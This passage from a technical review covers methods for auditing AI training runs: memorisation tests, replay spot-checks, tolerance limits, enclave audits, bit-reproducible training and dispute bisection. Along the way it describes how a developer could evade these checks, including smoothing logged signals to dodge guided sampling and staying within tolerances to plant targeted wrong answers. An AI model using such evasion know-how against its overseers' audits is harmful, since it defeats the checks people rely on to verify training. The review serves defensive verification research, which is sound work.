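To test omissions, they left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a GPT-2 segment and again sampled 1%, repeating the test with 20 random seeds. The estimate λ consistently separated complete segments from those with omissions, even at 5%, the smallest omission they tried. That is still a large omission, roughly 25 million of a segment's 490 million or so tokens. For complete segments, λ was close to zero in GPT-2 and the two larger Pythia models but not in the smallest. Even in the billion-weight model, λ was about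 0.05 when the checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart, so the test can't rule out an omission of up to 5% at that spacing.

The memorisation test can't detect added data, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test. When the researchers added 50% more web text to one GPT-2 segment, or computer code equal to 5% of its data, the memorisation scores looked normal. But the weights moved noticeably further than in neighbouring segments, and replaying the segment gave a clear mismatch. In the smallest Pythia model, replay also exposed the addition of 1/32 more data. If a developer removes an equal amount of declared data to keep the weights' movement normal, the omission test may catch the removal.

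Choi and colleagues combine the defences in one procedure. The auditor recomputes the seed, checks the starting weights against it, and runs the low-compute tests on every segment. The auditor then selects for replay any segments that look odd, along with some picked at random. The random ones matter because a developer who added data to every segment would raise all the distances together, so none would stand out. Excluding replay, the tests use as little as 1.3% of the training compute.

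Choi and colleagues describe their methods as heuristic and as an opening proposal, and they left open how to set the threshold at which a distance counts as suspicious. The tests miss small additions of data, such as a few copyrighted documents, and very small direct edits to the weights. Choi and colleagues also didn't test what happens when a developer combines several kinds of cheating that the tests catch only one at a time, or hides a large weight change behind a false learning rate.

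### Tests since 2023

The memorisation test works only if the order of the training data leaves a trace in the weights. *Position* (2026), which calls for research on how models change during training, reports that early experiments found no effect of order on memorisation, but that better methods later confirmed one.

Some of the strongest evidence comes from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test of whether one model descends from another. The test checks whether a model assigns higher probability to passages that came later in a known training order. It requires that order and the finished model, but no checkpoints. The effect on any one passage is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the researchers used up to a million short passages. They tested more than 40 descendants of Pythia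 and OLMo, another open family, with base models of 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the chance of such a strong correlation in an unrelated model was at most about one in 100 million. In one OLMo model, the order of the first pass was still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens.

The same test found an almost certainly false declaration about a widely used model. According to its documentation, one Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but its probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates. The chance of that happening by accident was about 10⁻⁶⁰. An auditor can use the test to check the declared order even when the developer has lost its checkpoints, but it can't show that the developer added no other data.

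Nguyen and colleagues tested more directly whether fabricated records could be detected, but on networks with at most about 500,000 weights. In their set-up, a researcher submits checkpoints and a log of gradient statistics for every step. The verifier trains a reference model, compares the statistics, and replays ten random segments. In the fabricated runs, the researcher trained for only part of the declared time and filled the rest of the log with slightly altered copies of earlier statistics.

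No statistical detector could reliably spot these runs. The detectors scored a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Replay did much better, catching fabricated runs at roughly the rate probability theory predicts. When 10% of the run was missing, 31% to 47% of the fabricated runs passed, depending on the type of network. When 30% was missing, 2% to 4% passed, and when half was missing, none did. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. The replays took less than 1.5 seconds.

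A loose tolerance can let an incomplete segment pass, as happened in one of the runs. Calculations in the image network weren't exactly repeatable, so the verifier had to allow an error of up to 0.65, on a scale where 1 means that the recorded weights never moved. One replayed segment was missing the last 15 of its 50 steps but still passed, with an error of 0.58.

The memorisation test may not fail in the same way as these statistical methods. The detectors of Nguyen and colleagues relied on numbers the researcher reported, which are easy to copy. In the scheme of Choi and colleagues, the auditor calculates the losses from the saved weights, so a forger has to produce weights that give the right losses. However, Nguyen and colleagues didn't test records designed to pass replay, the kind that defeated Proof-of-Learning.

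No published experiment appears to have tested the 2023 defences against forged records on models as large as today's leading ones. The largest model in the original tests had a billion weights. Xia and colleagues have since audited the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model, but they used sealed records and replay rather than memorisation.

### More constraints, and inspecting the code

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, collect further conditions that an auditor could impose on a training record. Each one removes some of a forger's freedom:

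| Condition | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Starting weights come from a verified seed | A "random" start chosen to lie near the finished weights |
| Data order comes from a verified seed | Data arranged to steer the weights |
| Total computing is limited | Forgeries that need a lot of extra computation |
| Activations (the numbers passed between layers) and optimizer memory are reproducible | Checkpoints that fit the record although the calculations behind them don't |
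| Values logged by the chips or by taps on the network are reproducible | Records invented after the run |
| Values appear at set times or in a set order | Changes made to the record afterwards |
| Weight changes have no sudden jumps | Spliced runs |
| Checkpoints have memorised recent data | Invented checkpoints and omitted data |
| Losses fit scaling laws, which predict performance from model size and data | Runs that claim more computation than they used |
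| Gradients differ from batch to batch | Data built to push any model in one chosen direction |
| Changing the data, weights or code has the expected effect | Code that gives the recorded answer whatever its input |
| Every model in large-scale use has a declared training history | Switching to an undeclared model after the audit |
| Training code has the structure of gradient descent | Code that copies in stored weights |

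Baker and colleagues say that it is unclear which of these conditions would be enough, and that researchers have done only limited experiments even on the ones from Choi and colleagues.

The condition on code deals with a weakness of replay itself. An auditor usually replays a segment with the developer's own program. If that program loads the expected weights from a hidden place in the data instead of calculating them, the replay will match perfectly. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would require the code to have separate parts that do only what gradient descent needs:

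gᵢ = gradient of the loss for weights Wᵢ on batch Xᵢ

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

The update rule u can use current and past gradients, which covers the common optimizers, but it has no direct access to the data. Baker and colleagues also suggest limiting the rule's length, for instance to under 10,000 characters, so that it can't contain billions of stored weights. Honest code can include unusual rules, such as the one in OPEN-1B that skipped updates when training became unstable, so an auditor would need a way to approve exceptions. The auditor would also need to inspect the loss function, because an unusual one could move the weights towards a chosen target.

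Hidden behaviour in a program is normally very hard to find, because almost any input could trigger it. Baker and colleagues think the auditor's task is easier. The declared data is already fixed, so the auditor only has to check that the code behaves properly on that data. They suggest using mathematical proofs about the code, which would restrict how developers write it, or having an AI model inspect it.

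They propose similar checks for the data. The auditor could compare word frequencies with those of ordinary text, measure how well an existing model predicts the data, or ask the developer to show where a random sample came from. The source might be a public collection, a seller or, for synthetic data, the program that generated it. These checks could expose text that hides stored weights or disguises what the model is learning. They could also wrongly flag unusual but legitimate data, such as text in a rare language, and a developer might tamper with the supposed source.

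### Data that the model generates itself

The seed defence requires a complete dataset before training begins. In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes answers, receives scores for them and then trains on the results, so much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way. The answers used at step 100 depend on the weights after step 99, which depend on the starting weights and therefore on the seed. But the seed depends on a hash of all the data, including those answers, so the developer can't calculate it until training is over and can't start training without it.

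Choi and colleagues offer a partial solution for data that arrives in large instalments. The developer derives a new seed for each instalment and uses that seed to order the data in it. The instalments have to be large enough that the developer can't search for a convenient order. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, while the 32-bit number in the seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a developer could find a value that produces nearly any order it liked. Choi and colleagues therefore say their method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

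A random order would also give weaker protection in reinforcement learning. A random order makes forgery harder because the developer has to choose the data before knowing the weights. In reinforcement learning, the developer already has the current weights when the new data appears and could add examples designed to suit them.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor check how the data was produced by loading a checkpoint, having the model generate its answers again, and comparing them with the record. A tiny rounding difference can change which word the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could remove this randomness during generation with little overhead. The auditor would then also have to reproduce the scoring and the weight updates.

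## Replay experiments with planted deviations

A developer can cheat without inventing checkpoints. For instance, it can run the training but skip updates, change the learning rate or drop part of each batch. In 2026 several groups planted deviations like these in training runs and tested whether replay detected them. Most of the groups studied fine-tuning that a customer pays a developer to do.

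### One audit from start to finish

ReplayAudit, the system of Xia and colleagues, has five phases:

1. Pre-commit: the customer and the developer fix the base model, the settings, the data and the rule for choosing the sample, and publish the hashes.
2. Train and commit: after every step, the developer hashes a record of the states before and after it, the batch, the loss, the learning rate and the size of the update, meaning how far the weights moved. Every few steps it also saves the full training state.
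3. Seal: the developer publishes a single root hash for all the records, together with a hash of the final weights, and the auditor acknowledges it.
4. Challenge: a new random number determines which steps the auditor will check.
5. Replay: the auditor recomputes each chosen step from the checkpoint before it, comparing every state and reported number on the way.

In the main trial, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and saved a checkpoint every five steps. They planted three deviations. At step 19 they reported a loss that was 0.25 too high, at step 35 they reported an update size of zero, and at step 51 they skipped the update. The random draw of ten steps included 35 and 51 but not 19. The first seven passed. Step 35 failed because the replay gave an update size of 0.085, and the audit stopped there. It had recomputed 34 steps in 145 seconds, while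 the training had taken 363 seconds. Separate, targeted checks of steps 19 and 51 found the other two deviations.

The trial used a simplified version of the protocol. The random number came from a local generator instead of a public source, and the auditor checked the hashes of the batches but not whether the batches belonged to the agreed dataset. In tests on a tiny model, a developer could swap the base model undetected when the records omitted the hash of the settings, and could add undeclared data undetected when they omitted the batch hash.

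ReplayAudit allows no mismatches, even small ones, because its fixed order of addition lets an honest replay match exactly. In separate runs, replay reproduced all 2,100 steps exactly: 900 on a 7-billion-weight model, 900 on an 8-billion-weight model and 300 on a 14-billion-weight model. For the two smaller models, the fixed order changed accuracy by at most 0.011 percentage points.

### Letting training signals guide the sample

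An even random sample ignores any hints in the developer's log. ReplayAudit uses two of them, the change in loss since the previous step and the size of the update. For each, it measures how unusual a step's value v is:

z = |v − median| ÷ (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

If the median update size is 0.08 and the median distance from that median is 0.01, an update of 0.32 has a z of about 16. A step's anomaly score is the sum of its two z values. The 15% of steps with the highest scores form a high-anomaly group, from which the auditor draws about 80% of the sample. The rest comes from the remaining steps. The score affects only which steps the auditor samples, and a step can fail only on replay.

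In a run of 200 steps, the group has 30 members, and a sample of ten takes eight steps from the group and two from the 192 steps that remain. Suppose the developer altered five steps, three of them in the group. The first eight picks miss all three with probability 0.379, and if they do, the other two picks miss all five with probability 0.948. The chance of picking at least one altered step is 1 − 0.379 × 0.948, or 64%, compared with 23% for a uniform random sample of ten. If none of the altered steps is in the group, the chance drops to 5%.

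Xia and colleagues tested both kinds of case on a 7-billion-weight model, with three 200-step runs for each deviation and five altered steps per run. When they multiplied the learning rate by four, 9 of the 15 altered steps fell in the high-anomaly group. When they skipped updates, only 1 of 15 did, fewer than the roughly two expected by chance. This is probably because the learning rate fell steadily during the run, so late updates were small and a missing one didn't stand out.

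An auditor using an even sample needed 74 picks to have a 90% chance of picking an altered step. With guided sampling, the auditor needed 19 picks for the learning-rate changes. For skipped updates, the auditor needed 92 guided picks in two of the runs and 33 in the third.

The developer also writes the log that guides the sample. When the researchers replaced the signals at the altered steps with smoothed values, none of those steps remained in the group, and the number of picks needed again rose to 92. The smoothed values would fail a replay, but the altered steps would fail anyway, so the developer loses nothing by smoothing. Only the evenly drawn part of the sample helps against a developer who does this.

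### What the guided audits cost

The researchers measured audit times on a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained for 100 steps with a checkpoint every five. They planted deviations in three runs and calculated how many picks would give at least a 90% chance of choosing an altered step. They then timed audits of that size on an honest run, so that no audit would stop early. When five steps had quadrupled learning rates, guided sampling needed 12 picks, compared with 37 for uniform sampling, and cut the median audit time by 49%. When ten steps did, it needed 6 picks instead of 20 and cut the time by 67%. When five updates were skipped, none of them in the high-anomaly group, guided sampling needed 46 picks instead of 37 and took 38% longer.

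Each pick costs more than one step of replay. A pick in second to fifth place in its segment takes two to five steps. A pick in first place takes one, plus another five to check the previous step's loss, because the score depends on the change in loss. The average is just under four, which is how checking all 100 steps separately came to 395 replayed steps. If the picks fall evenly across the places in a segment, the costs are as follows:

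| Planted deviation | Sampling | Picks | Steps replayed (estimate) | Measured time | Time ÷ training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 learning-rate changes | Even | 37 | 146 | 265 s | 3.0 |
| 5 learning-rate changes | Guided | 12 | 47 | 135 s | 1.5 |
| 10 learning-rate changes | Even | 20 | 79 | 189 s | 2.2 |
| 10 learning-rate changes | Guided | 6 | 24 | 63 s | 0.7 |
| 5 skipped updates | Even | 37 | 146 | 265 s | 3.0 |
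| 5 skipped updates | Guided | 46 | 182 | 365 s | 4.2 |
| Any | Every step | 100 | 395 | 766 s | 8.8 |

The last column uses a separate 100-step training run of a model the same size, which took 87.5 seconds. Xia and colleagues don't name the chip used for that run, so the ratios are rough. The two successful guided audits used 47% and 24% as many steps as the run but took about 150% and 70% as long, because an audit also has to load the model, restore checkpoints and compare records.

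Sampling makes little sense for a run this short, because an auditor could check all 100 steps by replaying it from beginning to end. Sampling becomes worthwhile in longer runs. If a developer altered 5% of a 10,000-step run, 45 steps picked uniformly at random would have a 90% chance of including an altered one. With the same checkpoint spacing, the auditor would replay about 180 steps, or 1.8% of the run. Guided sampling could reduce that further, but uniform sampling would already achieve most of the reduction.

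The savings of 49% and 67% also depend on information that a real auditor wouldn't have. The researchers set the number of picks by looking up which steps they had altered and how many of those were in the high-anomaly group. Suppose an auditor makes 12 guided picks, enough to catch learning-rate changes, but the developer has skipped five updates, all outside the group. The chance of picking at least one of them is 11%, while 12 even picks would have a 48% chance. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of cheating to expect is therefore safer with an even sample, or with one that takes a much larger share of its picks evenly.

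These percentages count only direct picks, so they understate the chance of detection. The researchers audited each of the three altered runs with guided, even and complete checking, and all nine audits ended in rejection. The honest run passed all 29 of its audits.

### Statistical screening against spot-checks

Guided sampling uses the developer's log to decide where to replay. SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues' system, also uses the log to judge the run itself. Its statistics couldn't detect partly fabricated runs, but the experiments included other kinds of cheating. They covered 2,700 training runs on three kinds of small network, with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights. One network classified particle-physics data, one distinguished cats from dogs, and one compressed and reconstructed images of handwritten digits.

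Besides making up parts of runs, the researchers planted two kinds of deviation. They reversed the sign of 10%, 30% or 50% of the numbers in each gradient, or corrupted the same percentages of the training data.

The screening compares the log with statistics from the auditor's reference model. The most useful statistic was the effective signal, which measures how far the numbers in a gradient point the same way:

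η = (mean of the gradient's entries)² ÷ (mean of their squares)

If a gradient has ten entries that all equal 1, η is 1. Reversing the sign of one entry lowers the mean to 0.8 and leaves the squares unchanged, so η falls to 0.64. Reversing a share s of the entries multiplies η by about (1 − 2s)². The auditor rejected runs whose average η was below 40% of the reference value, which should catch reversals of more than about 14% to 18% of the entries. In the experiments, this check caught every run with 30% or 50% of the entries reversed. With 10% reversed, it caught no runs on two of the networks and 29% of runs on the cat-and-dog network.

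The replay spot-check caught every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data, even at 10%. Those deviations affect the whole run, so every replayed segment failed.

Adding the screening to the spot-check caught no additional cheating. On two of the networks, the results were the same with and without it, and no honest runs failed. On the cat-and-dog network, the full system rejected 4.4% of honest runs, partly because of the screening. Screening on its own was also hard to calibrate. The researchers tuned it to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs, but with a newly trained reference model it rejected an average of 5.2% to 9.6%, depending on the network.

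The screening also accounts for most of the audit's time, which is 1.5 to 2.3 times that of retraining. For a physics network with 300,000 weights, retraining took 24.8 seconds and the whole audit took 51.6 seconds, of which the ten replays took only 0.38. The auditor also replayed segments of the reference model's training to set the tolerance for the spot-check. A much shorter honest run might be enough for that, although Nguyen and colleagues didn't try one.

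They identified two gaps in their protocol. The developer seals the record after each pass through the data, and the auditor then draws some segments from that pass. If the auditor always draws ten segments over the whole run, a developer who has seen all ten knows that the rest won't be checked and can fake it. Choosing each segment independently with a fixed probability would prevent this. The protocol also doesn't require each segment to start where the previous one ended, so a developer could submit segments from one run and the final model from another. The auditor could catch this by comparing the hash at the end of each segment with the one at the start of the next, and the last hash with that of the submitted model.

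### Telling rounding from tampering

An auditor whose chips differ from the developer's needs a tolerance, which gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets the tolerance by measuring how much results differ between chips when the training is honest. Before the developer starts, someone trains honestly for a short stretch and replays that training on several kinds of GPU. The researchers used ten, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD.

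After replaying a segment, the auditor computes the gradient on the same batch at the developer's final weights for that segment and at its own, then takes the difference for each weight. Most earlier methods reduce such differences to one overall distance, which can hide a large change to a few weights. OVIG instead uses 23 points in the distribution of differences, such as the median, the 90th percentile and the maximum. At each point, it limits both the absolute difference and the difference relative to the gradient's size. The limits are three times the values from the honest replays, and a segment has to stay within all 46 limits.

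Honest segments rarely failed. Even without the threefold margin, at most 0.43% of 3,000 honest steps fell outside the limits. With the margin, the rate was at most 0.1% when the researchers changed the maximum text length or the set of trained layers. The highest rate, 1.1%, came when they applied limits measured on mathematics problems to general instructions. At that rate, an honest developer would have about a 24% chance of failing an audit of 25 segments. The auditor therefore has to measure the limits on data similar to the customer's.

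The researchers tested two language models, an image classifier and an image generator, with segments of 1 to 4,000 steps. In each test, they altered 200 of 1,000 segments. The alterations were dropping a tenth of a batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating with less precise numbers, and changing the input (by a single token in the language models). The check rejected all of the altered segments and none of the honest ones. With one-step segments, the differences in the altered segments were typically between about 700 and two million times the limits. The auditor checked every segment in these tests, but a real audit would check only a sample.

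Su and colleagues also tested an attack by a developer who knows the limits and tries to stay within them. At each step, this developer adds a little of a second gradient, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer on a chosen example. The researchers chose examples on which the right answer narrowly beat the runner-up, and searched for the largest addition that would pass. The attack changed 86% of the targeted answers of a 4-billion-weight language model when there was no check, and none under OVIG's limits.

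Other checks did worse against the same attack. Measuring the distance between the two sets of weights, as Proof-of-Learning does, stopped the attack when segments were one step long but had no effect when they were 2,000 steps long. The researchers' version of the memorisation test by Choi and colleagues didn't stop it either. Ordinary performance tests wouldn't have revealed the attack. An image classifier that gave the wrong answer on all ten targets still scored 93.06% overall, compared with 93.14% for the honestly trained version.

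This attacker could only vary the strength of one fixed addition. A more capable one would search for an addition that fits under the limits. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attacker in federated learning, where many participants train on their own private data and send only gradients to a central server. To check them without seeing the data, OPFL replays sampled steps inside secure multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly process data that none of them can read. The replay handles numbers differently from a GPU, so OPFL also relies on measured limits. The attacker made 200 attempts on each of three models, and none both passed the check and changed the targeted prediction. Rival checks that limit the overall size of a gradient, or of its largest entry, let up to 99.5% of attempts succeed on the smallest model. But every attempt altered a single step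 by at least 1% of the gradient's size, so the experiment provides little evidence about smaller changes repeated over thousands of steps.

In the OPFL experiments, limits based on 20 honest steps rejected 32% of honest steps when the texts became twice as long, while limits based on 100 rejected none.

OVIG's overhead depends heavily on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. Su and colleagues modelled a fine-tuning run of a million steps that trains 25 million weights, with a committee of five auditors checking 5% of the segments. With a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, verification adds 14.3% to the cost of training, not counting measuring the limits. With a checkpoint after every step, the total is 16.5 times the cost of unverified training, and storage grows from 46 gigabytes to 91 terabytes. Checking 1% of segments instead of 5% lowers the added cost to 3.1%, but raises the deposit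 needed to deter cheating from about $493 to $2,436. A measured tolerance avoids the slowdown from ReplayAudit's fixed order of addition and lets the auditor use different chips.

### Auditing a model in pieces

The replays in ReplayAudit and OVIG require the auditor to see the trained weights, which companies that sell access to a model through a website usually won't allow. In AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, the replay runs in a secure enclave on the developer's machines, and the customer learns only the result. An enclave has too little memory for a large model, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few steps.

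The developer records the numbers that enter and leave each block, both in the forward pass, which produces the prediction, and in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. It also records the block's weights and optimizer memory at the start and end of its steps. The enclave can then recompute one block without the rest of the model. The numbers passed from one block to the next have a single hash, so the developer can't record blocks that are each correct but whose inputs and outputs don't match.

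Larger blocks have fewer boundaries to record. For a 14-billion-weight model, blocks of two layers by four steps slowed training by 28%, and blocks of four layers by 16 steps slowed it by 11%. But each larger block took about four times as long to check and accumulated more rounding error. Even with the larger blocks, the record of a run on only 2,048 examples took up 179 gigabytes.

AFTUNE's published detection rates are calculations. Jin and colleagues counted the fewest blocks that each kind of cheating must touch and put that number into the sampling formula. For an 8-billion-weight model and blocks of four layers by eight steps, the results were:

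| Deviation | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half the steps | 5%, chosen evenly | 99.3% |
| Replacing 10% of the data | 20%, chosen evenly | 35.9% |
| Replacing 10% of the data | 10%, all next to the input | 97.8% |
| Changing 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, chosen evenly | 50.0% |

False data enters the model at the first layers, so it directly affects only the blocks there. Those are about an eighth of all blocks, and a budget of 10% covers most of them. Targeting them is a better use of signals than ReplayAudit's, because where data enters is a property of the model that the developer can't disguise. But an auditor who checks only those blocks would miss tampering in the other layers.

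The 8-billion-weight run has about 128 such blocks, and each takes 48 seconds to check. Checking a 5% sample in one enclave therefore takes about five minutes, roughly five times as long as the 63-second training run, although several enclaves can share the work.

Jin and colleagues also looked for harmful changes small enough to hide in the rounding error. In training, the smallest harmful weight changes they found were orders of magnitude larger than the error, so a tolerance could separate the two. But when they checked a finished model's answers using 16-bit numbers, the error was sometimes as large as a change that altered the answer, so they recommend at least 32-bit numbers for that check.

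### From fine-tuning to full training

In these experiments, replay nearly always exposed an altered segment once the auditor opened it. The only reported exception was the incomplete segment in SciCheck. The main uncertainties are whether auditors would have the resources to replay enough of a large run, and whether a cleverer forger could defeat replay.

ReplayAudit can use frequent checkpoints because it audits LoRA training, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. For a 7-billion-weight model, a checkpoint of the added weights and their optimizer memory took 61 megabytes. If the developer trained all 7 billion weights with AdamW and stored the weights and the optimizer's two running averages as 32-bit numbers, each checkpoint would take 84 gigabytes, almost 1,400 times as much. Saving one every five steps would be impractical. Saving them less often would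 make the segments longer, so the auditor would have to replay more steps for each segment picked, and a tolerance would have to allow for more rounding error.

The researchers also chose the deviations themselves. Skipping an update or quadrupling the learning rate leaves a large numerical mismatch, so detecting it shows that the system works against a developer trying to save money. It is weaker evidence that the system would catch a developer who designs a record to pass replay. The adaptive attacks on OVIG and OPFL come closer to that case, but the same people designed both the attacks and the defences.

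None of these studies audited the training of a language model from random starting weights. Fine-tuning begins with a model whose hash both sides already know, so the auditor doesn't need to verify the starting weights. In full training, the auditor also has to verify the random initialization and check the record of a much longer run, usually spread over many chips.

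## A complete training run that anyone can replay

An auditor checking a fine-tuning job can often use the same type of chip as the developer, as Xia and colleagues did for their exact replays. Matching the hardware is harder when a developer trains a model from random starting weights on dozens of chips and invites the public to check the run, because people own many kinds of computers. They can check the run without allowing for small numerical differences only if training produces the same bits on all their machines.

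Ordinary training may not produce bit-identical results, even on one type of chip. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes pairs of runs that shared a base model and a seed but ran without a setting that fixes the order of calculation. In short tests, their losses matched for the first two steps and differed from the third step onward.

Most training software has a deterministic mode, which makes a calculation give exactly the same result each time it runs on the same machine. Donaghy and colleagues point out that this is weaker than bitwise reproducibility, which means getting the same bits on different hardware. A run can repeat exactly on one type of GPU and still produce different results on another type, or on a CPU.

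### Getting the same bits on different machines

Gensyn trained OPEN-1B using RepOps, its own library of mathematical operations. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) introduced the library, and OPEN-1B used a later version that gives identical results on ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs. To do this, the library needs a single rule for each thing that these machines do differently.

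Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms, so RepOps adds them in the same order on every chip. This still leaves room for parallel work. Multiplying two matrices produces a grid of results, each a separate sum, and a chip can compute many of these sums at once as long as it adds the terms within each one in the set order.

Machines also differ in how they multiply two numbers and add a third. Some round only at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.11 − 1.36 gives 0.00530 with one rounding. With two roundings, the product 1.3653 first becomes 1.37, and the answer is 0.01. RepOps always rounds after both the multiplication and the addition.

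Numbers extremely close to zero cause another mismatch. Apple GPUs replace them with zero, while ordinary processors and Nvidia GPUs normally keep them. RepOps makes every machine replace them with zero, because Apple GPUs can't keep them.

An ordinary random number generator produces a sequence, which a GPU divides among thousands of parallel threads in a way that depends on the chip. RepOps instead calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position, so the number at position 5,000 is the same on every machine, however the machine divides the work.

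The data order must not depend on the size of the cluster either. In many training programs, changing the number of chips changes the batches. Donaghy and colleagues instead define one long stream of text windows, W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, and assign them to chips by a fixed rule. With R chips, chip r gets window Wₘ whenever m divided by R leaves remainder r. With 48 chips, for example, chip 5 gets windows 5, 53 and 101. A single chip gets every window, but the batch contains the same windows either way. The program shuffles each data source using a hash of its name. Python's built-in hash can change every time the program starts, so the developers used a standard one that doesn't.

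Finally, the chips have to combine their gradients in a fixed order. OPEN-1B trained on six machines with eight GPUs each. Each machine added its eight gradients in numerical order, and the machines then combined their totals in pairs:

((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆)

An auditor with one device calculates the 48 shares one after another and adds them in the same pattern as the cluster, because adding the machine totals from left to right could give different last digits. Averaging also needs a rule, since some machines divide by 6 and others multiply by a rounded value of 1/6, so the cluster and the auditor's program both multiply.

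### Recording the rounding instead

An earlier demonstration did not control the order of addition. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) had the developer calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's output to 32 bits. Differences between chips begin in the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails to remove them when two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3.

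The developer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. The log must mark only values near a rounding boundary. Suppose the developer gets 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, while the auditor gets 2.9999. If the auditor also rounded down, it would get 2, although ordinary rounding would have correctly given 3.

Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier with 23 million weights from a random start and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. They used three types of Nvidia GPU. With the log, the developer and auditor got identical weights for every pairing of their GPUs, which rounding alone did not achieve. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

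Storage is the main obstacle to using this method on a large run. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the logged decisions at each step, but the developer couldn't tell in advance which ones, so it had to store an entry for every value it rounded. For GPT-2, the compressed log took 20 megabytes per step of 512 tokens. At that rate, a log for OPEN-1B's 400 billion tokens would fill about 16 petabytes, and the actual log would be larger because OPEN-1B is a larger network and would need more space per token.

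A developer who knows which chip the auditor will use could also choose the rounding direction in close cases, because the auditor copies the directions recorded in the log. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the developer couldn't use this to plant a backdoor of their choice, because they would still have to use the agreed data and settings. The researchers don't establish exactly how much the developer could achieve this way.

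### Turning a dispute into a search

When honest machines always produce the same bits, any mismatch means that somebody made an error or cheated, and it is possible to find the exact step where this happened. If an auditor and a developer accuse each other, a referee can settle the dispute with very little computation, using a method that Arun and colleagues trace to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum.

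Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, and both parties have hashed the training state after each one. They agree on the starting state but not on the final one. The referee first compares their hashes for the state after step 50,000. If the hashes differ, the parties diverged in the first half. If they match, a divergence must lie in the second half. The referee then halves the remaining stretch in the same way. If the developer cheated at step 37,412, the search goes like this:

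| Comparison | State after step | Hashes | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | Differ | 1 to 50,000 |
| 2 | 25,000 | Match | 25,001 to 50,000 |
| 3 | 37,500 | Differ | 25,001 to 37,500 |
| 4 | 31,250 | Match | 31,251 to 37,500 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 15 | 37,411 | Match | 37,412 to 37,414 |
| 16 | 37,412 | Differ | 37,412 |

A dispute over 100,000 steps takes at most 17 comparisons, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072, and doubling the length of the run adds only one more. The parties always agree on the state at the start of the remaining stretch and disagree on the state at its end, so the search must finish at a step where they started from the same state and got different results. The referee could then recompute that step.

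Hashing every state takes time, though. Arun and colleagues report about 15 seconds for one state of an 8-billion-weight model on an ordinary processor. In Verde, their system for settling disputes, the parties hash a limited number of checkpoints and send all the hashes at once, instead of repeatedly halving the disputed stretch. They then rerun the disputed stretch with closer checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints per round, a dispute over 100,000 steps shrinks to 1,000 steps, then to ten, then to one. Each party reruns 1,010 steps, or about 1% of the training. Storing the first 100 checkpoints of an 8-billion-weight model takes a few terabytes for the weights alone. With 20 checkpoints per round, storage falls to a few hundred gigabytes, but the parties rerun just over 5% of the training.

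Verde then continues the search inside the disputed step. A step consists of many operations, such as multiplying two matrices or updating a block of weights. Each party lists them in order with hashes of their inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry that differs. What happens next depends on the difference:

- If the parties list different operations, the referee looks up which one the agreed model requires.
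- If they list different inputs, the referee checks which input hash belongs to the starting state or to the earlier operation that produced it.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes that one operation.

Recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model, and even the largest operations can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. The hash of each state is the root of a Merkle tree built from this list of operations, so neither party can give one account when comparing steps and another when comparing operations.

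This saves work for the referee but not for the auditor. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, the auditor retrains the entire model before the search begins. In Verde, the customer pays at least two parties to do the whole job. The audit cost ratio is therefore at least 1. At least one party must also be honest, because the referee accepts a false model if they all cheat.

The search is still useful after a sampled audit. If a 100-step segment fails to match, seven comparisons identify the disputed step, and an outsider can confirm the error from one operation and its inputs. The developer has to cooperate, and Srivastava and colleagues count a late or missing hash as a failed audit.

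Arun and colleagues built the dispute system, but their published tests mainly measure how much RepOps slows down a single GPU:

| Model | Task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | Training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | Training | A100 | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Training | A100 | 67% |
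| Llama, 8 billion weights | LoRA fine-tuning | A100 | 126% |

The slowdown was greatest for small matrices, because a fixed order of addition leaves more of the chip idle. All the tests used 32-bit numbers. At the time, RepOps couldn't guarantee matching results when several GPUs shared the work, so it couldn't be used for most serious training runs.

### The OPEN-1B run

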